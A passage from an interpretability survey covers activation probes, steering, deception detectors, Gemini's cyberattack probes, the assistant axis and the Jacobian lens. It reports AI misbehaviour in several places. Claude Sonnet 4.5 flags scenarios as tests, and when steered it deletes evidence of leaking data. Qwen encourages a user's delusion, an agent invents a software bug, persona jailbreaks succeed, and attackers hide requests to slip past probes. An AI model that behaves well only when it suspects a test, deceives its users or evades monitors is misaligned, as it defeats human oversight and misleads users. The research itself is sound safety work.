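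The other four premises support doing other work alongside circuit analysis. Self-repair is a reason for more careful interventions in any approach. Long chains of reasoning call for explanations on a larger scale, but a model still produces them one forward pass at a time. Useful work without circuits shows that safety research needn't wait for them, but it is little evidence of what they might eventually make possible. A shortage of time is a good reason for a particular team to change its priorities, but it would justify the whole field abandoning circuits only if they had no prospect of producing useful results soon enough. Nanda and colleagues think one more researcher would probably do more good on proxy tasks, but they do not call for reverse-engineering to end.

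## Directions in activation space: probes and steering

Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John" by identifying the attention heads responsible. A researcher with less time or a much larger model could instead collect the model's activations on many sentences about each name, find the direction in which the two sets differ, and use it to predict or change the answer, without knowing which heads produced the difference. This approach treats a direction as representing a whole concept, such as honesty or being tested.

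They can ignore the components because everything in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. If **r̂** is a direction of length 1 that stands for a concept, the amount of the concept in an activation **x** is the dot product **r̂**·**x** (multiply matching entries, then add up). This equals

**r̂**·**x** = Σ **r̂**·**o**(*c*),

where **o**(*c*) is what component *c* has added to the stream. Circuit researchers study the terms of this sum, while work on directions studies the total.

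### Cells or populations

Zou, Phan and colleagues named the approach representation engineering in *Representation Engineering* (2023), and borrowed a contrast from cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, explains thinking by particular neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, explains it by the activity of whole populations of neurons. To explain how a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, a Sherringtonian follows the signal from neurons that detect motion to neurons that add up the evidence. A Hopfieldian treats the joint activity of all the neurons as one point in a space, describes the decision as the path the point takes, and considers single neurons important only for how they shape the space.

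Zou and colleagues classed circuit research as Sherringtonian and wanted a Hopfieldian counterpart for AI. They also doubted that circuits could fully explain a network, even in principle, because some image networks and language models keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This is the weakest part of their case, because the backup heads in GPT-2 small were also redundant and still belonged to a circuit. A better argument is the practical one that researchers can already find and change directions for concepts like honesty in models whose circuits nobody has mapped.

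### The arithmetic of a direction

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the work into reading representations and controlling them. Both can start from the same subtraction. A researcher collects activations at one layer for texts with the concept and texts without it, averages each group, and takes the difference:

**r** = mean(**x** with the concept) − mean(**x** without it)

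To read the concept, she can measure how far a new activation lies along **r**, or train a linear probe, which outputs a probability

*p* = σ(**w**·**x** + *b*).

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses the weights **w** and the offset *b* that best separate labelled examples. To control the concept, she can steer by adding a multiple of **r** while the model runs,

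**x** → **x** + α**r**,

with a negative α to push away from the concept. Or she can ablate the direction, removing whatever part of the activation lies along it:

**x** → **x** − **r̂**(**r̂**·**x**), where **r̂** = **r**/‖**r**‖.

Suppose activations had only two entries, averaging (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it. Then **r** = (2, 0) and **r̂** = (1, 0). Take a new activation, (2.5, 1). A probe with **w** = (1, 0) and *b* = −2, which puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, gives the concept a probability of about 0.62. Steering with α = 0.5 moves the activation to (3.5, 1). Ablating the direction subtracts 2.5 from the first entry and leaves (0, 1).

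That result differs from a typical activation without the concept, which would be near (1, 1). Ablation removes everything along the direction, including the part that both groups share, so it can create an activation unlike any the network normally produces.

In a real model, the two groups of texts also differ in unintended ways. If the honest answers in a dataset are shorter than the dishonest ones, **r** will partly represent length. Zou and colleagues therefore used pairs of texts that were as similar as possible apart from the concept. They put each text into a template that asked how much of the concept it contained, recorded the activation at the last token, and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then took the direction along which these differences varied most. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

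They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability yielded an average accuracy of 32.3% across three sizes of Llama-2-Chat. Asking the model to rate the truth of each answer in words raised this to 47.2%. Choosing the answer that lay furthest along the truth direction gave between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. They did not train on labels, but used a few to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction meant "true". They concluded that the models often knowingly give answers that conflict with their own concept of truth.

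### Presence, use and identity

That conclusion needs more than an accuracy score. A good score shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. The claim that the direction is the network's concept is stronger still, because it requires the direction to respond to that concept alone and capture all of it.

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, so its accuracy may not show what information the model represents. Researchers in computational linguistics ran into this problem early. According to Barez and colleagues, they used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of the information in language models' activations, including syntactic categories and sentence length. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check. They trained probes to read parts of speech from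 ELMo, a language model of the time. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on those tags. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They called the difference between the accuracy on parts of speech and the accuracy on random tags selectivity.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have memorised much more. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

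Later researchers disputed the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued that control tasks don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although another test in the paper had suggested it was selective. Activations can help with a control task even though its tags are random, because each tag depends on the word's identity, which the activations contain.

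Researchers still use the general idea, with controls that fit the question better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

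**Use.** In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information and seeing what the model could no longer do. They tested BERT, an early transformer, on word prediction. Removing one direction rarely removes a property, because other directions also carry it. So they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, trained another on what remained, and continued until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives some of their results, with accuracies in percent.

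| Property | Directions removed | Guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can read all three properties, but the model's predictions depend on only two of them. Removing information about where phrases start did not make the predictions worse. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much the model's predictions depended on the property.

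They removed the information at the last layer, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Removal can also take away other information that lies in the same directions. To check this, they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the part that predicts words. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but not for grammatical relations, which had taken 738 directions to remove, so the procedure had also destroyed other information.

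Zou and colleagues recommend a similar range of evidence. A researcher can check whether activity along a direction correlates with the concept, stimulate or suppress that activity, remove it, and finally restore it to see whether the behaviour recovers.

A direction can pass all of these tests and still represent something broader or narrower than its label. Researchers base the label on how they chose the texts, but the network may group those texts by some other property. Tools such as the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, can help researchers find a better label. The main test is whether the direction behaves as the label predicts on texts unlike the ones used to find it. Probes for deception have often failed this test.

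### Deception probes

A lie detector that worked on activations would be very useful for safety, because a model that lies well can't be caught from its text alone. Early probes distinguished true statements from false ones, but a model can say something false by mistake. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes their method as using pairs of contrasting instructions, so that the training examples differ in intent as well as truth.

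*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* later reported that these probes often flag innocent fiction and role-play as deceptive. They may be detecting something like the difference between factual and creative writing, which would also separate honest answers from deceptive ones in many datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that on Liars' Bench, a collection of different kinds of lie, other detectors often failed when they moved from one kind to another, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

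Good accuracy on a single dataset is weak evidence that a probe can detect deception in general. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance in the smallest models, but reached 70–80% accuracy in models above 7 billion parameters and more than 90% in versions trained to reason.

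Even a probe with 90% accuracy would raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose that 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive, and that a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the honest ones. It will catch 9 deceptive answers and raise 999 false alarms. A probe used on real traffic therefore needs a far lower false alarm rate than a test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers would require.

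### Probes built for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of a service, whereas having a second language model check every request could double it. Some harmless requests, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened, look a lot like attacks. When the team chose the alarm threshold, it gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

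The simplest design scores each token with a linear probe and averages the scores:

*f* = (1/*n*) Σ **w**·**x**ⱼ

Averaging works tolerably on short prompts but fails on long ones, because an attacker can hide a short request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code and barely change the average. The team's better designs base their scores on the most suspicious passage. The probe it selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares this probe with two linear probes and with a prompt that asks Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge the request. The last column combines the error rates shown with several others, weighted as described above.

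| Detector | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
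| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

Taking the peak lets the linear probe detect long attacks but causes many more false alarms. The selected probe performs almost as well as the prompted model and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. The work led to probes in the public version of Gemini. However, Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence, and the column on disguised attacks shows how often a new style of prompt can get past the probe.

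The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so it is no longer a single direction. Hewitt and Liang found that this kind of probe could memorise the most. That hardly matters to an engineer who has tested the detector on new data, since she only needs the information to be present. But researchers may learn less from the best monitors about how a model represents an attack than they would from a linear probe that performs worse.

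### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Directions can also represent a model's character traits. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated procedure uses a plain-language description of a trait to produce responses that show it and responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait and to check whether a round of training has shifted the model's character. They can also subtract it to suppress the trait when further training has made a model worse.

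In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the character that a chatbot plays by default. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they generated 1,200 responses by combining five system prompts with 240 questions, then averaged the activations over the responses that fitted the role. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The researchers defined the *assistant axis* as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles.

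Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour as expected. Qwen normally names its developer when asked about its origins, even when told to play an economist. When steered away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Jailbreaks that ask the models to adopt a harmful persona worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time without steering, and much less often when the models were steered towards the assistant end.

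Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track models during conversations in which other AI models played the users, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three target models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's delusion about having discovered a new kind of mind. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and little on its own previous position. So "persona drift", as Lu and colleagues call it, seems to be more a response to changes in the conversation than a shift that builds on itself.

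To prevent the drift, they used a gentler intervention than steering. *Activation capping* leaves an activation alone unless it falls below a minimum τ along the axis **v**, and then raises it to that minimum:

**x** → **x** − **v** · min(**v**·**x** − τ, 0)

With **v** = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (2.5, 1) stays the same, and (0.5, 1) becomes (2, 1). The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability, including mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings by comparing results on the same kinds of tests, so performance elsewhere could be somewhat worse.

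The axis measures distance from the default assistant character, not harmfulness. Answers tended to be more harmful further from the assistant end, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon characters lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Steering the Gemma and Llama base models, which had not been trained as assistants, with the same axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. This suggests that the assistant character comes partly from helpful human characters the models had already learned from text.

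Refusal of harmful requests also depends largely on one direction in many chat models, according to earlier work that Lu and colleagues summarise.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes in detail the steering experiment that DeepMind's team cited as an example of useful work. The experiment concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. One test gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence. It did nothing wrong in any of them, but in over 80% it said that the scenario looked like a test. It might have behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

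The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four came from one pair of prompts. For one, they subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction at every token.

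Every direction made the model mention tests less often, and some also made it take misaligned actions. The rate of these actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9%, but most directions produced a rate of 1–5% or had no effect on it. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the strength of the disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

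In one scenario, company emails show that the assistant has been leaking training material to students and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered model had not mentioned a test, so an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may have influenced its answer. But the steered model also skipped the discussion that usually comes before such an act, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may instead have made it reason less well, or put it into a state in which it took every available action.

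The results support a weaker conclusion than the one in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which says that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment and that steering partly repaired them. The 8–9% was the highest figure among 14 directions on only 100 prompts, and it was still below the rate of about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for the older model. On a third test, about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. If the new model had behaved well only because it noticed the tests, suppressing that awareness should have brought back much more of the older model's misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that the new model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, and that its behaviour had also improved for other reasons.

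The chosen directions might also represent something besides evaluation awareness, such as a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, since the prompt pairs contain nothing about good or bad conduct. The same uncertainty applies to research on other models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds its direction in six open models by contrasting real conversations with questions from honesty benchmarks, so the direction could partly represent the difference between conversations and test questions.

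Suppressing evaluation awareness does not always reveal worse behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a direction for evaluation awareness from two models and found no increase in self-preserving answers. It could not do the same for Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed signs of suspecting a test in 42.6% of cases, so it could not determine whether that model's low score was genuine. Probes and steering need access to activations, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading models. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

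### Where single directions fail

A fixed steering vector shifts activations the same way for every input. Zou and colleagues considered this a drawback and got much better results by computing a new vector for each input from two runs of the model under contrasting prompts, though this requires extra computation on every request. Steering away from the same persona can also have different effects in different models. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant persona, Qwen tended to describe itself as a human with an invented life, while Gemma tended to portray nonhuman characters. With stronger steering, both Gemma and Llama produced mystical, poetic text.

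Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the concept. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers along a direction that separates tests from real use. This changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, which random vectors did not, but it also modestly lowered accuracy on general tests. Anthropic had to choose the strength of its steering by trial and error, because weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced garbled text. A researcher who finds a steered model behaving badly therefore has to show that the behaviour isn't just the result of a general loss of ability. Random directions of equal strength are a useful control, but a meaningful direction may disturb reasoning in ways that a random one doesn't.

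Some concepts need more than one direction. When Boxo and colleagues repeatedly removed the best direction for detecting deception, as Elazar and colleagues had done for grammar, they found about 20 useful directions in one model and nearly 100 in two others. Many of these directions may detect features that merely accompany deception in the dataset, such as tone or length, rather than deception itself. Either way, ablating one direction can leave enough information for the network or another probe to recover the concept.

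Other concepts may lie on a curve. For example, a model might place the seasons around a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The vector from spring to summer is (−1, 1). Adding it to autumn gives (−2, 1), which is far from winter, so no single steering vector moves every season to the next. Ablating the first entry would make spring and autumn identical but leave summer and winter as distinct as before. A researcher would have to rotate the activation to move it around the circle, and ablate both entries to remove the concept.

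Lu and colleagues think that even the assistant's character is probably not a single direction in activation space. Their axis can still be used to predict and change behaviour, much as a straight line can closely approximate a short stretch of a curve. The approximation is most likely to fail when a researcher steers strongly or uses unfamiliar inputs.

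## Translating activations into words

To find a direction for honesty, a researcher has to choose that concept and collect examples of it before looking inside the network, so she is unlikely to find anything she hadn't already thought of. A sparse autoencoder finds features without anyone choosing concepts in advance, but someone then has to work out what each feature means. Other methods turn an activation directly into text. The simplest multiply it by a matrix and list single words, while the most elaborate train a language model to write paragraphs about it. Free-form text can express more than a list of words, but it can also include more invented detail.

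### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A transformer predicts the next token by multiplying its final residual stream by an output matrix *U*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix early, to the residual stream **x** at an intermediate layer:

logit lens(**x**) = softmax(*U* · norm(**x**))

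Here norm rescales the activation to a standard size, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then reads the few highest-ranked words. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing at an intermediate layer as at the last one. This is roughly true near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the stream. In earlier layers the assumption fails, and the top words are often meaningless fragments.

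In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this assumption with a measurement. Their Jacobian lens depends on how the final residual stream changes when the intermediate one changes slightly. If **x**(*t*) is the activation at position *t* and **z**(*t′*) is the final residual stream at position *t′*, the Jacobian ∂**z**(*t′*)/∂**x**(*t*) is a matrix of derivatives, one for each pair of numbers in the two lists. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

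*J* = average of ∂**z**(*t′*)/∂**x**(*t*), over all prompts and all positions with *t′* ≥ *t*

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by *J* and then proceed as the model does at its last layer:

Jacobian lens(**x**) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J***x**))

If *J* were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Each row of *UJ* is a direction for one token, and the further an activation lies along it, the more likely the model is, on average, to produce that token now or later.

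Without averaging over prompts, the derivatives would mix up what an activation represents with how the model uses it in a particular prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in all 1,000 prompts, and raises "eight" by 3 in the ten prompts that ask about legs. On any of those ten prompts, the direction appears to mean "eight". Over all 1,000, the average increase is 1 for "spider" and only 0.03 for "eight".

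An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's output, which makes it skip the intermediate steps. On one prompt whose answer was the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's real depth. On this scale, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, and the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found the steps more reliably than the other two, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues accept this because the directions that best predict an answer differ from those that best show how the model reached it.

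### A shared workspace

The lens finds representations that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model also uses these representations for much of its silent reasoning. They borrow the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised brain processes run in parallel without awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read.

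The researchers call the readable part of the model's activity the J-space. Since a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, the token directions could express any activation. The J-space therefore includes only activations that are sums of a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. They split an activation into a J-space part and a remainder by searching for the sum of this kind that is closest to it.

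In their main intervention, a swap, they measure how much of an activation lies along each of two token directions and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". They used swaps and other interventions, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to test for five properties that conscious access has in people.

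First, the model can report what is in the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked near the top of the lens output just before the answer. When researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the J-space, the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers also tested whether the model could bring a thought to mind on purpose, as people can. They told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", along with "thinking" and "imagery". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". The copied sentence mentioned neither task. A concept appeared in the lens less often when they told the model to ignore it than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it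 at all.

The model also uses the J-space for reasoning that it never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the spider first. The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap changed the answer directly because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8".

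The rest of the activation may represent the same concepts, so these swaps do not show that the J-space matters more. To compare the two, the researchers built a second representation of each concept without the lens, by subtracting activations much as one would to find a steering vector. They split this representation into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each separately. The table gives the share of trials in which the swap worked. For the last column, they also held the concept's J-space activity at its original value, so that later layers could not write the new concept back in.

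| Task | Variance in the J-space part | Swapping the J-space part | Swapping the remainder | Swapping the remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering a two-step question | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

A small part of each representation therefore produced most of the effect. This is the best evidence for the workspace claim, because the researchers did not use the lens to find the representations they split.

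The fourth property is that many different operations can use the same content. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports, for example, that the same swap of "France" for "China" changed the answers to four questions about France, giving Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

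Finally, routine processing does not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model had to break lines of text at the right width, which requires counting characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. It answered 46, and a swap changed the answer to 65.

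The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer. Its content is readable only between about layers 38 and 92. In earlier layers the words are mostly noise, and in later layers they are predictions of the next token. Within the readable range, about 25 token directions are active at once, but many of them belong to the same idea. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point.

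To find out what the J-space is needed for, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest token directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for the words the model was about to produce. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero when the range was widest. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. But it could still write fluently, judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. It solved school mathematics problems much better when it could write out the steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them in the J-space.

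The researchers also tried changing the contents of the J-space through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. On a scale where 1 means passing the invented bug off as real, the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more common in the lens, and removing the directions for such words brought the score back to 0.22.

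### Outside assessments

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes responses from two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, a group of researchers who study AI consciousness, and Neel Nanda.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, which a transformer does not have within a single forward pass. In people, entry to the workspace is all or nothing, and their first draft noted that the paper had not shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the blend, but from about layer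 38 they settled near one country or the other.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long have a more basic doubt. In the theory, the workspace connects separate modules, and the paper does not show that language models have any. Without modules, it is less clear what broadcasting information would mean. They think the results should modestly raise the probability that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain.

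Nanda cares less about the analogy than about whether models have some kind of working memory, and is persuaded that they do. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which will be relevant. Since many later circuits might use "basketball", it is efficient for them all to share one direction for it. One possible use is to output the word, which would explain why the direction can be found from derivatives of the output. It would also explain why later positions matter so much, since "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but may well come up soon. When Gurnee and colleagues ignored later positions, the lens was only slightly better than the logit lens on their tests.

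Nanda distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithms, and classes the Jacobian lens as a method for finding variables. The lens can show that a model represented 21 as an intermediate step in computing 49, but not which heads and neurons computed the 21, which a circuit researcher would also want to know.

With two junior researchers, Nanda also repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the lens. The results were mixed:

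- Swapping a chosen item had a weak effect on the model's report, though in the expected direction.
- The lens found intermediate steps in tasks that involved several languages or misspelt words.
- On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose directions are closely related.
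- The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The team also made a new finding with Qwen, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. One phrase, meaning "what does it mean", appeared after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be either prose or verse. Steering the model away from such phrases made it worse at noticing puns and continuing rhymes. If this holds up, the lens can sometimes reveal what a model is doing as well as the concepts it is using. Nanda warns, however, that the steering may just have damaged the model.

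*J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. More data did not help. Gurnee and colleagues had studied far larger models and say they do not know whether small ones have a comparable workspace, so the failure may show a limit of the method, the models, or both.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) observed that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. Their refinement, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the worst clusters. It also computes the derivatives differently and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it finds intermediate steps more reliably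 than the original lens.

Neither version can directly name a concept that lacks a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. A reader who sees "threat", "shutdown" and "leverage" cannot tell from the list who is threatening whom.

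### Activation oracles

A language model that writes about activations can express such relations. Training examples are hard to find, however, because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. LatentQA, a method from Pan and colleagues, avoids this problem by using conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the correct answer. In one example, a user tells the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, then asks whether it has any thought-provoking ideas to discuss. The explainer model is given activations from this conversation and asked how the assistant engages the user. It learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

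In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues named such models *activation oracles*. They showed that an oracle answers questions better if it first learns the more general task of reconstructing text from activations. In one version, the model receives a single activation and has to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before it.

An oracle lets a researcher ask a specific question, such as whether the model is aware of being tested, but the wording of the question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles to read Claude Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. Others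 had been trained for so long to reconstruct text that, on one test, they ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead. The researchers deliberately kept the training recipe simple, and training on a wider range of questions might reduce these errors.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer *V* receives an activation in place of an ordinary token and writes an explanation *e*. The reconstructor *R* receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original by minimising

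average of ‖**x** − *R*(*e*)‖², where *V* writes *e* after reading **x**.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes explanations, and training favours those from which the reconstructor rebuilds the activation best. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

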